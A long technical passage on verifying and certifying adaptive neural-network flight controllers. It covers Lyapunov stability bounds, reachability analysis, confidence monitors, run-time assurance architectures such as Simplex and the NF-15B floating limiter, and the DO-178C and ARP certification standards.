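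V′ ≤ −|e|·[k·|e| − D + L·(v² − M·|v|)]

The new part grows with the square of the weight error, so V now falls if either error is large enough:

- |e| is greater than (D + L·M²/4)/k, or
- |v| is greater than M/2 + √(M²/4 + D/L).

With the invented values k = 4, D = 2, L = 0.2 and M = 3, the thresholds are 0.61 degrees per second for the pitch-rate error and 5 for the weight error. Raising the damping gain L to 2 lowers the weight threshold to 3.3 but raises the pitch-rate threshold to 1.6 degrees per second, because damping also pulls a correct weight towards zero.

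### What "ultimately bounded" means

The pitch-rate error can still exceed 0.61 degrees per second. V can fall while one of its two parts rises, so a large weight error can turn into a large pitch-rate error. With G = 0.5, V is at most about 25.2 when both errors are within their thresholds. If V starts below this value, it stays below it, but this only limits the pitch-rate error to √(2 × 25.2), or about 7.1 degrees per second.

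Raising G to 5 reduces this limit to about 2.3 degrees per second. Faster adaptation therefore seems better in the proof, but only because the equations contain no delay. In the earlier model with a delay, faster adaptation made the loop unstable.

Engineers call an error ultimately bounded if, after some time, it stays within a fixed limit. It may oscillate within that limit indefinitely. Jacklin and colleagues point out that engineers cannot use the theory to explicitly calculate either the limit or how long the error takes to come within it. The limit in the example was easy to calculate only because D and M were invented. On a real aircraft, both depend on the damage.

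The time is uncertain because both terms of the update rule contain the error. A wrong weight does not change while the error is zero, and the error could stay at zero through hours of quiet flight. A jam also changes W* suddenly, so V jumps and the argument must restart from the new value.

### The assumptions behind the full proof

Rysdyk and Calise (2005) give the general proof for networks with many weights in *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities*. They applied their method to a simulated XV-15 tiltrotor, which changes from an aeroplane to a helicopter by rotating its propellers upwards. An earlier version of the method was the basis for the NF-15B's second-generation controller.

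One of the three main assumptions in their proof is that the pilot's commands and their first two rates of change stay within limits. Larger commands may require slower learning. Another assumption is that the ideal weights are no larger than a known value, like M in the example. This is hard to justify for unforeseen damage, because the ideal weights depend on the damage.

The remaining assumption is needed because the network's output changes the command, which in turn changes the modelling error that the network is meant to cancel. Rysdyk and Calise require each change in output to cause a smaller change in this error, so that the two can settle. In a simple case, suppose each degree of control-surface movement changes the acceleration by b in the real aircraft and by b_m in the onboard model. One extra unit of commanded acceleration then produces b/b_m units of real acceleration, so the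 modelling error changes by b/b_m − 1. This change is smaller than 1 in size only if b/b_m is between 0 and 2.

A stabilator jam that halves the pitch response gives a ratio of 0.5, which is acceptable. The proof does not cover a surface that works in reverse, which gives a negative ratio, or one that is more than twice as effective as the model predicts, which gives a ratio above 2.

The proof also requires measurements of the aircraft's complete state, and it leaves out the dynamics and limits of the actuators. Rohrs's counterexample shows how much omitting a fast mode can matter. Rysdyk and Calise say that handling actuators better would be an important improvement. Their simulation included realistic actuators, but none reached its limits in the manoeuvres they tried.

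### Calculating the bound

Later researchers have partly overcome the limitation that Jacklin and colleagues described. In *Calculation of bounding sets for neural network based adaptive control systems*, Campa, Mammarella and colleagues (2008) derived a more accurate formula for the region that contains the errors, and used a simulated F/A-18 to show how each design parameter changes the region's size and shape. In *Bounding Set Calculation for Neural Network Based Output Feedback Adaptive Control Systems*, Fravolini (2011) avoided several approximations that analysts usually make, and again calculated the region for an F/A-18. In *LMI-based boundedness analysis of neuro-adaptive controllers*, Campa and Fravolini (2012) looked for regions that the tracking error cannot leave as long as the uncertainties stay within known limits. All three analyses still require engineers to set limits on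 the uncertainty beforehand.

The function V can also come from a computer search. In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari analysed a direct adaptive controller of the NF-15B type, but without the damping term. He fixed the form of V as the squared error plus b times the squared integral of the error. An algebra program then searched for a value of b that worked and found b = 10.

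The result holds for any damage and any network weights, provided that the network's output stays within 1 unit of the correction the aircraft needs. While the error exceeds 1 unit, V falls by at least 1 per second. This limits how large the error can get and how long it can stay above 1 unit. For example, if the error has just reached 1 and its integral is 0.5, then V = 1 + 10 × 0.25 = 3.5. The error must return to within 1 unit in 3.5 s, and it cannot exceed √3.5, or about 1.9, before then.

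However, the proof assumes that the network's output is nearly right, which is what the network is supposed to achieve. When Tiwari included the update rule, he had to assume that the damage and the network's inputs are constant to prove that the weights stay bounded. He calls constant inputs a strong assumption. In flight, the inputs change whenever the pilot moves the stick.

Tiwari found a weakness in indirect adaptive controllers that use recursive least squares, a method that updates a fitted line with each new measurement. While trying to state exactly when the estimates converge, he found a pattern of inputs for which they never do. With random variations of 0.1 percent added to this pattern, the estimates were still 10 percent wrong after 10,000 updates. The simulated controller was operating close to this pattern, and multiplying its data by a large constant made it learn faster.

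### The NF-15B's first learning network

The network that learned online in the 2003 flights was a different type, a dynamic cell structure. It places connected points among the data and moves or adds points until they reproduce the data's shape. A natural Lyapunov function V for this network is the mismatch between the points and the data. A Lyapunov proof shows that the network settles if the structure of the data it learns from stays fixed, but a failure changes the data's structure.

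In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues therefore proposed calculating four such measures continuously while the network learns. They tested this on data from an F-15 simulator. When the left stabilator stuck at 3 degrees, the measures rose sharply and then returned almost to zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 s. After the loss of half the right aileron, the measures took longer to settle.

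A spike in these measures shows that the network no longer matches its data, and a return to zero shows that it matches them again. But because the measures concern only the network, they could return to zero while a delay elsewhere in the loop kept the aircraft oscillating, provided the network had learned the new pattern.

### Pushing a set of states forward

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of possible states instead of one simulated flight. It starts with a range, such as every pitch-rate error between −1 and 1 degree per second. It calculates every output the network could give for that range, then every state the aircraft could reach by the next step, and repeats. If the set never touches an unsafe region, no flight that starts in the range can reach that region within the period covered.

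The exact set can have a very complicated shape, so most programs enclose it in a simpler, larger one. This is safe, because the enclosure contains every real possibility, but the excess can build up quickly. Suppose the network's correction always halves the error:

next error = e − 0.5·e

If the error starts between −1 and 1, its true range after ten steps is about −0.001 to 0.001. A crude program would calculate that the correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5 but would not track which correction belongs to which error. It would allow an error of 1 to combine with a correction that adds 0.5, so the calculated range would grow by half at every step. After ten steps it would extend from about −58 to 58, and the proof would fail even though the system is stable.

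Better programs track the relationship between each error and its correction. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) surveys several ways to do this. Some approximate the network by a polynomial around the current states, and others use shapes that preserve the relationship exactly for certain networks. Dividing the starting range into smaller pieces also helps but takes more computing time, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In the closed-loop examples the paper cites, researchers proved the safety of emergency braking and adaptive cruise control with networks of 50 to 200 neurons.

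Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, consider exact proofs impractical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, even when the aircraft is left out of the analysis. They recommend a statistical method that makes small random changes to an input, fits a bell curve to the network's scores for wrong answers, and uses the curve to estimate how often the network would fail. On networks of about 300 neurons, the estimates were within 1 percent of the exact results and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

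Fitting a curve to the scores can give estimates of failure rates far below the 3/n limit for n passed tests, but only if the curve is also accurate for very rare cases. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a bell curve. Their method also tests a fixed network's individual outputs, not its behavior in a closed loop.

### Why changing weights make this harder

The NF-15B's 23 weights are few by these standards, but every weight in an adaptive network is part of the state. Even a simplified pitch loop has nine changing quantities (the error, its integral and seven weights), and Tiwari found that models with only five were sometimes too difficult for the automated tools of the time. The equations are also nonlinear, because they multiply changing weights by changing inputs.

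If a network's weights have hard limits, engineers can analyse it without modelling the update rule, by assuming that the weights may take any values within those limits at every step. Suppose the next error is (1 − b·W)·e, where e is the current error, W is the weight and b is the effectiveness of the control surface. If b is 1 and W stays between 0.2 and 1.6, the multiplier (1 − b·W) lies between −0.6 and 0.8, so the error shrinks at every step however the weight changes. If a jam halves b, the multiplier lies between 0.2 and 0.9, and the error still shrinks. But if the upper limit on W were 2.5, the multiplier for the undamaged aircraft could reach −1.5, and the error could grow.

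Such a proof holds even if the update rule contains a mistake, as long as the software enforces the limits. It also gives engineers a reason for choosing a particular limit. But the proof must also cover sequences of weights that the real rule would never produce, so it may fail for a safe design.

Over a short period, engineers can analyze a smaller range of weight values. In the worked step from the first section, the weight changed at 1.16 per second. If that were the fastest possible rate, the weight could move by at most 0.58 in half a second, so an analysis of that half second would need to cover only values within 0.58 of the starting value.

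### How certain is the network?

Unlike a proof, which uses limits chosen before the flight, a confidence measure uses data from the flight itself. In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann describe software that puts an error bar around the network's output while the network operates. The software uses a Bayesian method, which treats each weight as a range of values, some more likely than others, and revises that range with each measurement.

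The two-weight network from the section on starting weights shows how this works. Suppose each weight starts with a variance of 1, and the measurement noise has a variance of 0.04. For a weight whose input is B, the standard formula after n measurements is:

1/(new variance) = 1/(old variance) + n·B²/0.04

After 100 measurements in which B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, the variance of the first weight has fallen to about 0.0004, while the variance of the second is still 1. If the pilot repeats the same manoeuvre, the 95 percent interval for the output is about ±0.04. If a new manoeuvre makes both inputs equal 1, the interval widens to about ±2. The tool can therefore show that the network has not yet learned enough for a new manoeuvre, even if it has performed perfectly so far.

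The variance can only fall in this formula, so a tool that responds to failures also has to discount old data or raise its noise estimate when the errors grow. Gupta and colleagues tested their tool on the F-15 simulator at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The interval was narrow before a canard failure, widened substantially afterwards, and then narrowed considerably as the pilot made further stick movements and the network adapted.

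According to Jacklin and colleagues, the tool needs only two settings, which engineers can calculate from preliminary information about the noise. They suggest that its output could also start and stop the learning. Its main weakness is that it cannot distinguish the best overall solution from one that is only best locally, so the interval can be narrow around a wrong answer.

The confidence monitor could miss other dangers. If it received the error after the dead zone was applied, its input would have been all zeros during Pilot B's roll oscillation, and it might have reported high confidence. It also measures uncertainty about the network's output, not the stability of the control loop, so it could report high confidence in a correction that arrives too late.

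Liu and colleagues monitored the network's inputs. Their software drew a boundary around 800 data points from 40 s of normal simulated flight and flagged later points that fell outside it. It detected both the stuck stabilator and the damaged aileron. But unfamiliar data are not necessarily dangerous. Because 40 s cannot include every normal manoeuvre, such a detector needs far more data to avoid false alarms.

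### Dividing one requirement between proof, test and monitor

These methods are most useful together. For example, two of the sample requirements from the section on software-in-the-loop testing are that, after a stabilator jam, the pitch-rate error must never exceed 6 degrees per second and must fall below 1 degree per second within 5 s. The figures below are invented.

Let k be the strength of the fixed feedback on the damaged aircraft, and let d be every other acceleration that pushes the aircraft away from its reference model:

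e′ = −k·e + d

If d never exceeds D in size, an error that starts below D/k cannot grow past D/k, because there the feedback is at least as strong as the disturbance. Suppose k is 4 per second, the jam contributes up to 12 degrees per second squared, and the network's weight limits keep its contribution within 8. Then D is 20 and the error cannot exceed 5 degrees per second. This leaves 1 degree per second for effects that the equation omits.

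| What engineers need to show | Method |
|---|---|
| The error stays within 5 degrees per second if k is at least 4 and d is at most 20 | Proof |
| The network contributes at most 8 | Proof from the input and weight limits, and replay tests to confirm that the software enforces them |
| The jam contributes at most 12, and k is at least 4 | Simulation, compared with flights with smaller jams |
| Delays, actuator lag and noise add less than 1 degree per second | Hardware-in-the-loop tests, including piloted runs |
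| The error falls below 1 degree per second within 5 s | Many closed-loop simulations with different starting weights, manoeuvres and flight conditions |
| The limits on d and the weights hold during this flight | Run-time monitor |

The proof alone does not justify installing the network, because the same calculation without the network gives a smaller maximum error, 12/4 = 3 degrees per second instead of 5. The proof limits the harm the network can do, but engineers have to measure its benefit by testing how quickly the error falls. Because that benefit varied between canard failures in the earlier simulations, they need to test each type of failure separately.

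The monitor can estimate d from the measured error and its rate of change, although noise makes the rate hard to measure. If d exceeds 20, disconnecting the network reduces it by at most 8. If the jam alone contributes more than 24, the error can exceed 6 degrees per second with or without the network, and the aircraft needs other protection.

Jacklin and colleagues warn that nobody knows how much more confidence several methods provide than one. Here the proof and the simulations depend on the same value of k. If the real feedback on a damaged aircraft is only half as strong, the proved limit doubles to 10 degrees per second, and the simulations will be too optimistic as well. Checking k against flight data would therefore be more useful than another analysis based on the same value.

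## Limiting what the network can do in flight

Run-time assurance uses a run-time monitor, which is simpler software that watches the network in flight and can limit or disconnect it. If engineers can trust the monitor and the conventional controller that takes over when the network is disconnected, the network can occasionally be wrong without endangering the aircraft.

Limiting what the network can do in flight changes what its own tests must show. Suppose the network sends a dangerous command once in 10,000 flight hours. The aircraft can still meet the target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours if the monitor and backup fail to deal with at most one in 100,000 of these commands. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the network's rate takes 30,000 simulated hours without a dangerous command, and demonstrating the monitor and backup's rate takes 300,000 simulated dangerous commands without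 a failure. Both are far easier than the three billion hours of testing needed for the network alone.

The monitor does not learn, so its tests do not depend on a learning history. Engineers assume the network sends the worst command it could and check that the aircraft survives until the monitor acts, so they no longer have to predict what the network will do. They still have to show through tests that the network helps after a failure and rarely triggers the monitor.

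A monitor may save little work at first. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) presents a case study of an automatic landing function that needed 848 software assurance activities with a monitor and 880 without. The savings were larger for later updates, because engineers could revise the complex function without repeating the work on the monitor. In one scenario, this cut the number of activities by up to a factor of seven. But Peterson and colleagues warn that defining the monitor's limits takes substantial effort, which the comparison did not measure.

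### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, the best-known design of this kind, dates from the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The computer scientist Lui Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with a fast but unverified program for sorting a list. A short, verified program checks the result. If the list is out of order or the fast program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts it.

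A flight control command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. The monitor can instead predict the state the command would lead to, and let the command through if the backup could still keep the aircraft stable from there. Sha cites an example in service, the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary one is stable.

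The complex part can also be a person. F-16 fighters have an automatic system that takes control from the pilot when a collision with the ground is imminent and returns it once the aircraft is clear.

### ASTM F3269

That system is the first worked example in F3269, ASTM International's standard for run-time assurance in aviation. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. That edition replaced a 2017 version and has an appendix on an adaptive neural-network controller for an uncrewed aircraft. The standard was written for uncrewed aircraft, but it may also apply to parts of crewed ones.

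ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) adds an input manager to the Simplex architecture, which checks sensor data for impossible or inconsistent values before the monitor and backup use them. The designer sets an outer limit that the system must never cross and an inner limit at which the backup takes over. After a switch, the backup may bring the system back inside the inner limit or hold it between the two. The whole arrangement counts as having failed only if the backup lets the system cross the outer limit.

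The standard also defines coverage as the set of conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one backup can keep the system safe. The designer must allow the arrangement to operate only within this set. Other requirements cover delays, jolts during switching and failures of the monitor. ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate and preventing rapid switching back and forth. It also warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

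*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the working group, explains that the monitor, switch and backup need the assurance level that the complex function's job would otherwise require. If an error in that job could be catastrophic, these parts need the highest level.

### The NF-15B's first monitor

The NF-15B especially needed a monitor because its research computer had no backup. The worst failure the team considered was a hardover, in which the network commands a rapid, large surface deflection and holds it. The pilots also required that disconnecting the network in steady flight change vertical acceleration by no more than 2 g and lateral acceleration by no more than 0.5 g.

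The first monitor enforced the flight limits that the pilot selected. Larson and colleagues describe a simulated pitch-up hardover in which the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g. The aircraft was already pitching up quickly, and the acceleration kept rising to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the response was unacceptable, but the lateral acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did not disconnect the network.

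Lowering the limit would not have been enough, because the monitor checked the aircraft's motion, which responds to a bad command only after a delay. The acceleration rose by 4.5 g after the disconnection. With the same overshoot, keeping the peak below 3 g would require a limit of −1.5 g, which the aircraft exceeds in level flight. An earlier disconnection would reduce the overshoot, but a limit low enough to work would also rule out ordinary manoeuvres.

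### The floating limiter

The team therefore added a second monitor, the floating limiter, which watches the network's commands. Researchers at West Virginia University had developed the idea with NASA. It places a window around each command. The command can change at any speed within the window, and the window follows it, but only slowly. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, give this rule for the upper edge:

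new upper edge = the smaller of (command + Δ) and (old upper edge + R × time step)

Here Δ is the distance from the centre of the window to its edge, and R is the drift rate, the maximum speed at which the edge can move outwards. The rule for the lower edge is the mirror image of this one.

The NF-15B's initial settings for pitch were a Δ of 52 degrees per second squared, a drift rate of 1 degree per second cubed, and a persistence time of 0.10 s. Suppose the command is zero and a fault suddenly changes it to 250. The limiter then works as follows:

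1. It cuts the command to about 52, the edge of the window.
2. It signals the network to stop learning. Otherwise the weights would keep changing in response to errors that the network's output could no longer correct.
3. It starts a persistence counter. If the command returns inside the window, the counter goes back to zero.
4. If the command is still at the edge after 0.10 s, or eight computing frames, the limiter disconnects the network.

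A pitch acceleration of 52 degrees per second squared for 0.10 s adds at most 5.2 degrees per second of pitch rate. At Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, holding that pitch rate would add about 2.2 g. The real peak should be lower, because the pitch rate starts to fall once the network is disconnected. In the simulated pitch hardover, the floating limiter held the peak to about 2.3 g, or 1.3 g above level flight.

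A command that grows more slowly than the drift rate never touches the edge of the window, so a separate range limit disconnects the network if the pitch command reaches 300 degrees per second squared.

### Settings that depended on the failure

A window tight enough to protect an undamaged aircraft would also block the correction for a real failure. The team solved this with three drift rates: a slow one before the failure, another for the first 3 s after it, and a third from then on. The rates varied with the type and size of the failure. For a stabilator jammed at trim, the pitch values were 1, 50 and 90 degrees per second cubed.

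This worked in the test programme because the team inserted each failure and knew what it was. In service, the limiter would have to identify the failure on its own. Suppose a real jam occurs and the network's correction rises steadily from 0 to 80 degrees per second squared over one second. With the drift rate still at 1, the correction would reach the edge after about 0.66 s, and the limiter would disconnect the network 0.10 s later, when the aircraft needed it. With a drift rate of 50, the limiter would allow the same correction.

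Faster drift also lets more faults through. At 90 degrees per second cubed, a faulty command could rise from zero to the range limit in 3.3 s without touching the edge of the window. The fixed controller would oppose it, and the original flight limits would still apply, but a test with sudden hardovers does not cover this kind of fault.

### Hardovers every half-second

To validate the limiter, the team ran it in simulation with a model of the loads on the airframe. The manoeuvres were full rolls with the stick halfway over, wind-up turns at 4 g and roll reversals at 3 g. Each run included one hardover, inserted 0.5 s later than in the previous run, so a 20 s manoeuvre needed 40 runs. A run passed if the loads stayed within 80 percent of the design limit load, which left a margin for errors in the loads model and uncertainty about the network.

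In two further runs, the hardover came 15 s into level flight with a simulated failure.

| Simulated failure | Peak without the limiter | Peak with the limiter | Forward fuselage load without the limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canard multiplier of −0.5 | 11 g | 2.5 g | Over 200% of the design limit |
| Left stabilator jammed at trim | 8.5 g | 2.5 g | Over 150% of the design limit |

With the limiter, the fuselage loads were well below 80 percent in both cases.

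Inserting the fault at different points in the manoeuvre is a good method, because the same hardover is more dangerous in a 4 g turn than in level flight. The half-second spacing still leaves gaps, because an aircraft rolling at 100 degrees per second rotates 50 degrees between insertions. Engineers could start with a coarse spacing and then use a finer one around the highest loads.

With the largest stabilator jams and canard failures, the limiter also sometimes disconnected the network needlessly, either within a few frames of engagement or during the manoeuvre, usually because of the pitch command. Driving the simulation with recorded pilot inputs avoided this, but the limiter was unchanged, so a pilot who moved the stick as the script did would probably still lose the network.

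### Detecting a fault in time for a safe handover

Any monitor has to act while the backup can still recover the aircraft. Peterson and colleagues use three nested sets of states to define when that is. The first and largest set contains the states that count as safe, with a margin for uncertainty. The second contains the states from which the backup can recover the aircraft without leaving the first set. The third contains the states from which the aircraft will still be in the second set at the monitor's next check, whatever the network does in the meantime. The network may stay in control only while the aircraft is in the third set.

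Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that the bank angle must stay below 60 degrees and the aircraft is at 30. The backup can slow a roll by 100 degrees per second squared, a faulty network can speed it up by 200 degrees per second squared, and the monitor checks every 0.1 s. If the roll rate is p degrees per second, the aircraft will bank another p²/200 degrees before the backup can stop the roll.

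| Roll rate now | Greatest bank if the backup takes over now | Greatest bank if it takes over 0.1 s later, after a fault | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40° per second | 38° | 53° | Leave the network connected |
| 60° per second | 48° | 69° | Switch now |
| 80° per second | 62° | 89° | Already too late |

In the middle row, the monitor has to switch to the backup before anything has gone wrong, because the next check might be too late. If damage halves the backup's control over roll, the monitor already has to switch at 40 degrees per second, and at 60 it is too late. Engineers therefore also have to calculate the limits for the damaged aircraft. The time allowed must include sensor delays, the switch itself and the actuators.

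The handover can also disturb the aircraft. If the network is supplying a large correction for a jam, disconnecting it removes that correction at once. Fading the correction out over half a second would soften the jolt but leave a faulty network partly in control for longer. The backup can add to the disturbance if its error integral has built up while it was not in control. Engineers should test handovers from steady flight and from states the network has produced, including those with large weights.

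### Missed trips and false trips

A monitor that reacts faster also reacts more often to harmless events, as the persistence counter shows. Suppose noise pushes a healthy command past the edge of the window in 1 percent of frames, at random. At 80 frames per second, an hour has 288,000 frames. The last column uses the NF-15B's pitch window of 52 degrees per second squared.

| Frames in a row needed to disconnect | Delay | False disconnections | Pitch rate a hardover can add |
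|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 s | 2,880 per hour | 0.65° per second |
| 2 | 0.025 s | 29 per hour | 1.3° per second |
| 3 | 0.0375 s | 1 in 3.5 hours | 2.0° per second |
| 4 | 0.05 s | 1 in 350 hours | 2.6° per second |
| 8 | 0.10 s | Practically none | 5.2° per second |

These figures are too favourable because real disturbances are not random from frame to frame. A gust or an abrupt stick movement can last for dozens of frames, and a short counter will not filter it out. In one simulation by Napolitano and colleagues, control-surface activity during demanding pilot inputs caused an early monitor to switch back to the conventional controller after each of the first three engagements. Engineers therefore need to measure false trips in long simulated flights with turbulence and vigorous manoeuvres, and missed trips in separate runs with inserted faults.

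The choice of signals also affects which faults the monitor detects and how soon. Napolitano and colleagues began with 36 signals based on tracking errors, network outputs and weights. One simulated failure showed up in the network's output but not in the sum of its weights, and another showed up in the weights but not in the output. They still cut the signals to six, the tracking error and network output in each axis, to make the monitor easier to validate. The monitor could have detected some faults sooner with more signals or with tighter limits on those six, but tighter limits would also have caused more false alarms.

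### Faults that the monitor and network share

The calculation with 10,000 hours and one in 100,000 commands multiplied two probabilities, which is valid only if the monitor fails independently of the network. Peterson and colleagues therefore call for a search for faults that could affect both. For example, if both use the same angle-of-attack sensor and its reading sticks, the network may send a bad command that the monitor does not detect.

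The NF-15B avoided some of these faults. The monitors ran on the flight control computers, separate from the research computer that held the network. The floating limiter also checked the command itself, so it could detect a sudden jump even if a motion sensor was bad. The first monitor depended on the measured motion, so it lacked this protection.

A second neural network would be a weak monitor for the first if both learned from the same data. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of learned components remain vulnerable to correlated faults, and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. A measure of the network's own confidence has a similar weakness if it uses the same error signal as the network.

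### Safety nets and run-time checking in 2025 and 2026

Christensen and colleagues call their combination of a collision-avoidance network and a small table of corrections a safety net. It corrects only errors that engineers found beforehand. The software checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. For horizontal manoeuvres, the combination took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table. It guarantees agreement with that table only at the grid points. An earlier safety net by other researchers covered continuous regions between grid points, but for a much more restricted set of encounters.

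This method suits fixed networks. In an adaptive network, each weight update could create errors that are not in the table, and there is no complete table of correct answers for a damaged aircraft.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu propose a check that does not depend on the network's weights in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025). It uses a barrier function, a formula that is positive or zero in a safe region and negative in unsafe states. If the formula meets certain conditions, the system cannot leave the safe region. Proving these conditions everywhere can take too long. A simple method that uses 100 grid points for each of six quantities would need a trillion points. Their monitor therefore checks only the region the system could reach in the near future, and warns before the system reaches a state where the conditions fail.

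If the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and the fail-safe action needs h seconds, each check must look 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish in less than ε seconds. With observations every 0.1 s and a 1 s recovery, the monitor has to check the next 1.2 s in under 0.1 s. Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a satellite rendezvous task and found it added little computing time. To use it with an adaptive flight controller, engineers would also need a reliable outer limit on how the aircraft could move after damage, which is hard to obtain for unforeseen damage.

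### A backup that cannot fly the damaged aircraft

The argument for adaptive control is that a conventional controller may not cope with severe damage. If so, switching to a conventional controller may not save a severely damaged aircraft.

Simulations by Napolitano and colleagues give this objection some support. They tested a fixed controller alone and with each of three types of network. On its own, the controller handled every case except a right stabilator locked at 8 degrees. Adding either of two networks let it handle that case, but adding the type used on the NF-15B did not. The objection therefore applies to some severe failures, though adding a network does not guarantee that the aircraft can survive them.

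The NF-15B flights could not show whether the conventional controller could handle a damaged aircraft. In the monitor that Napolitano and colleagues designed, switching back to that controller also removed the simulated failure, so it always took over an undamaged aircraft. This was sensible for a flight test, but a real jam would remain after the switch.

False trips make the problem worse. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 one-hour flights with a severe jam, the network goes hardover in 10, and without a monitor those 10 aircraft are lost. A monitor that catches all 10 but also trips falsely on 100 other flights causes 110 handovers to the backup. If the backup can save only half of these damaged aircraft, 55 are lost. With these numbers, the monitor reduces losses only if the backup fails in fewer than 10 of the 110 handovers, or about 9 percent.

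This difficulty remains under the ASTM standard. A failure that no backup can handle lies outside the coverage, and Nagarajan and colleagues advise designers either to develop another backup or to prohibit operation in uncovered conditions. Prohibition can rule out flight at a certain speed, but it cannot prevent a failure such as a jammed stabilator.

One reply is to use a more capable backup. The original Simplex design favours simple controllers because engineers must verify the backup in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace this verification with checks during operation, so the backup can itself be a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the general approach, in which the system keeps the most recent trajectory it has found safe and can revert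 to it at any time. Mehmood and colleagues proved their version safe and used it to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16s, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on predicting the aircraft's motion correctly, so a damaged aircraft would need an updated model.

A human pilot can also be the backup. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that has flown for two decades with a neural adaptive controller and a safety pilot ready to take over. This works only if the pilot can control the aircraft without the network. A pilot also needs longer to react than the 0.10 s that the NF-15B's limiter allowed in pitch.

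Peterson and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that the conventional controller normally flies the aircraft and a damage-adaptive one takes over only when the conventional one can no longer control it. A faulty network then cannot disturb a healthy aircraft unless the monitor switches to it by mistake. The drawback is that the network has to start learning during an emergency. If it uses direct adaptation, letting it learn beforehand with its output disconnected would help little, because its weights could drift to their limits.

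Which arrangement is safer depends mainly on how often the backup can fly the damaged aircraft. Engineers can measure this in simulation by disconnecting the network at many different times after each kind of failure and leaving the failure in place.

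## What aviation regulators and standards require

However a manufacturer uses an adaptive neural network, a regulator has to approve the design before the aircraft can carry passengers. Regulators expect separate evidence for the aircraft, its systems, its software and its electronic hardware, with written records that connect them. They currently have no accepted way to include a network that learns in flight in those records.

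### Which standard covers which level

| Level | Standard | What engineers have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and systems | ARP4754B | The requirements are correct and complete, and the finished systems meet them |
| Safety assessment of both | ARP4761A | How serious each failure would be, and how likely it is |
| Software | DO-178C | The code does what its requirements state, with no unintended functions |
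| Electronic hardware | DO-254 | The same for complex chips and circuits |

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the ARP documents, and the US standards body RTCA publishes the DO documents. These documents are not laws. Regulators accept such standards as one way to show compliance, and an applicant (the company seeking approval) may propose another.

Engineers begin with a safety assessment, in which they list the aircraft's functions and classify the effect of each function's loss or malfunction. A catastrophic effect normally requires development assurance level A, a hazardous one B, a major one C and a minor one D. The level determines how much evidence the engineers need. DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A software, 62 for level C and 26 for level D.

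### One requirement, down to the code and back up

Take the earlier sample requirement that the pitch-rate error must fall below 1 degree per second within 5 s of a stabilator jam. Suppose a conventional controller meets it by switching to stored gains. With invented numbers, the requirement passes through these levels:

1. Aircraft: the pilot shall be able to continue the flight and land with either stabilator jammed. The safety assessment classes loss of pitch control as catastrophic, so the function gets level A.
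2. System: after a jam, the pitch-rate error shall fall below 1 degree per second within 5 s.
3. Software and hardware: the software shall select the gains for the measured jam angle within 0.1 s, and the computer shall finish each control step within 0.0125 s.
4. Software design: for jam angles from 3 to 5 degrees, the gain Kp shall be 2.4.
5. Code: one line sets Kp to 2.4.

Verification then proceeds from the code back up to the whole aircraft. A reviewer traces the line of code to the design requirement. A software test supplies jam angles of 2.9, 3, 4, 5 and 5.1 degrees and checks which gain the code selects. Engineers measure code coverage and repeat the tests on the flight computer, where they also measure timing. A hardware-in-the-loop test with a simulated aircraft shows whether the error falls within 5 s, and engineers check the simulation against flights with an artificial jam.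 The safety assessment combines these results with the failure rates of the sensors and actuators.

Under these standards, each test is evidence only for the requirement at its own level. The software test confirms that Kp is 2.4, but it cannot show that 2.4 is the right value for a damaged aircraft. The aircraft's behaviour is assessed at the system level.

### Where a learned or changing function breaks the chain

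A trained network replaces the single number 2.4 with thousands of weights. Reviewers can still trace the code that multiplies and adds the weights, but they cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement, because a training program chose it. A presentation on the machine learning standard planned by SAE International and EUROCAE (RTCA's European counterpart), *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), locates the gap in the low-level design, which a machine develops and nobody can trace directly to what the function needs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of DO-178C and related standards to this shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

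In an adaptive network like the NF-15B's, traceability breaks at a different point. People wrote the update rule, and it is short, so reviewers can trace every line of its code to an equation and testers can cover every decision. But they cannot conclude from the equation that the error will fall within 5 s, because that depends on the aircraft, the damage and the earlier flying. The number that corresponds to 2.4 does not exist when the regulator approves the aircraft.

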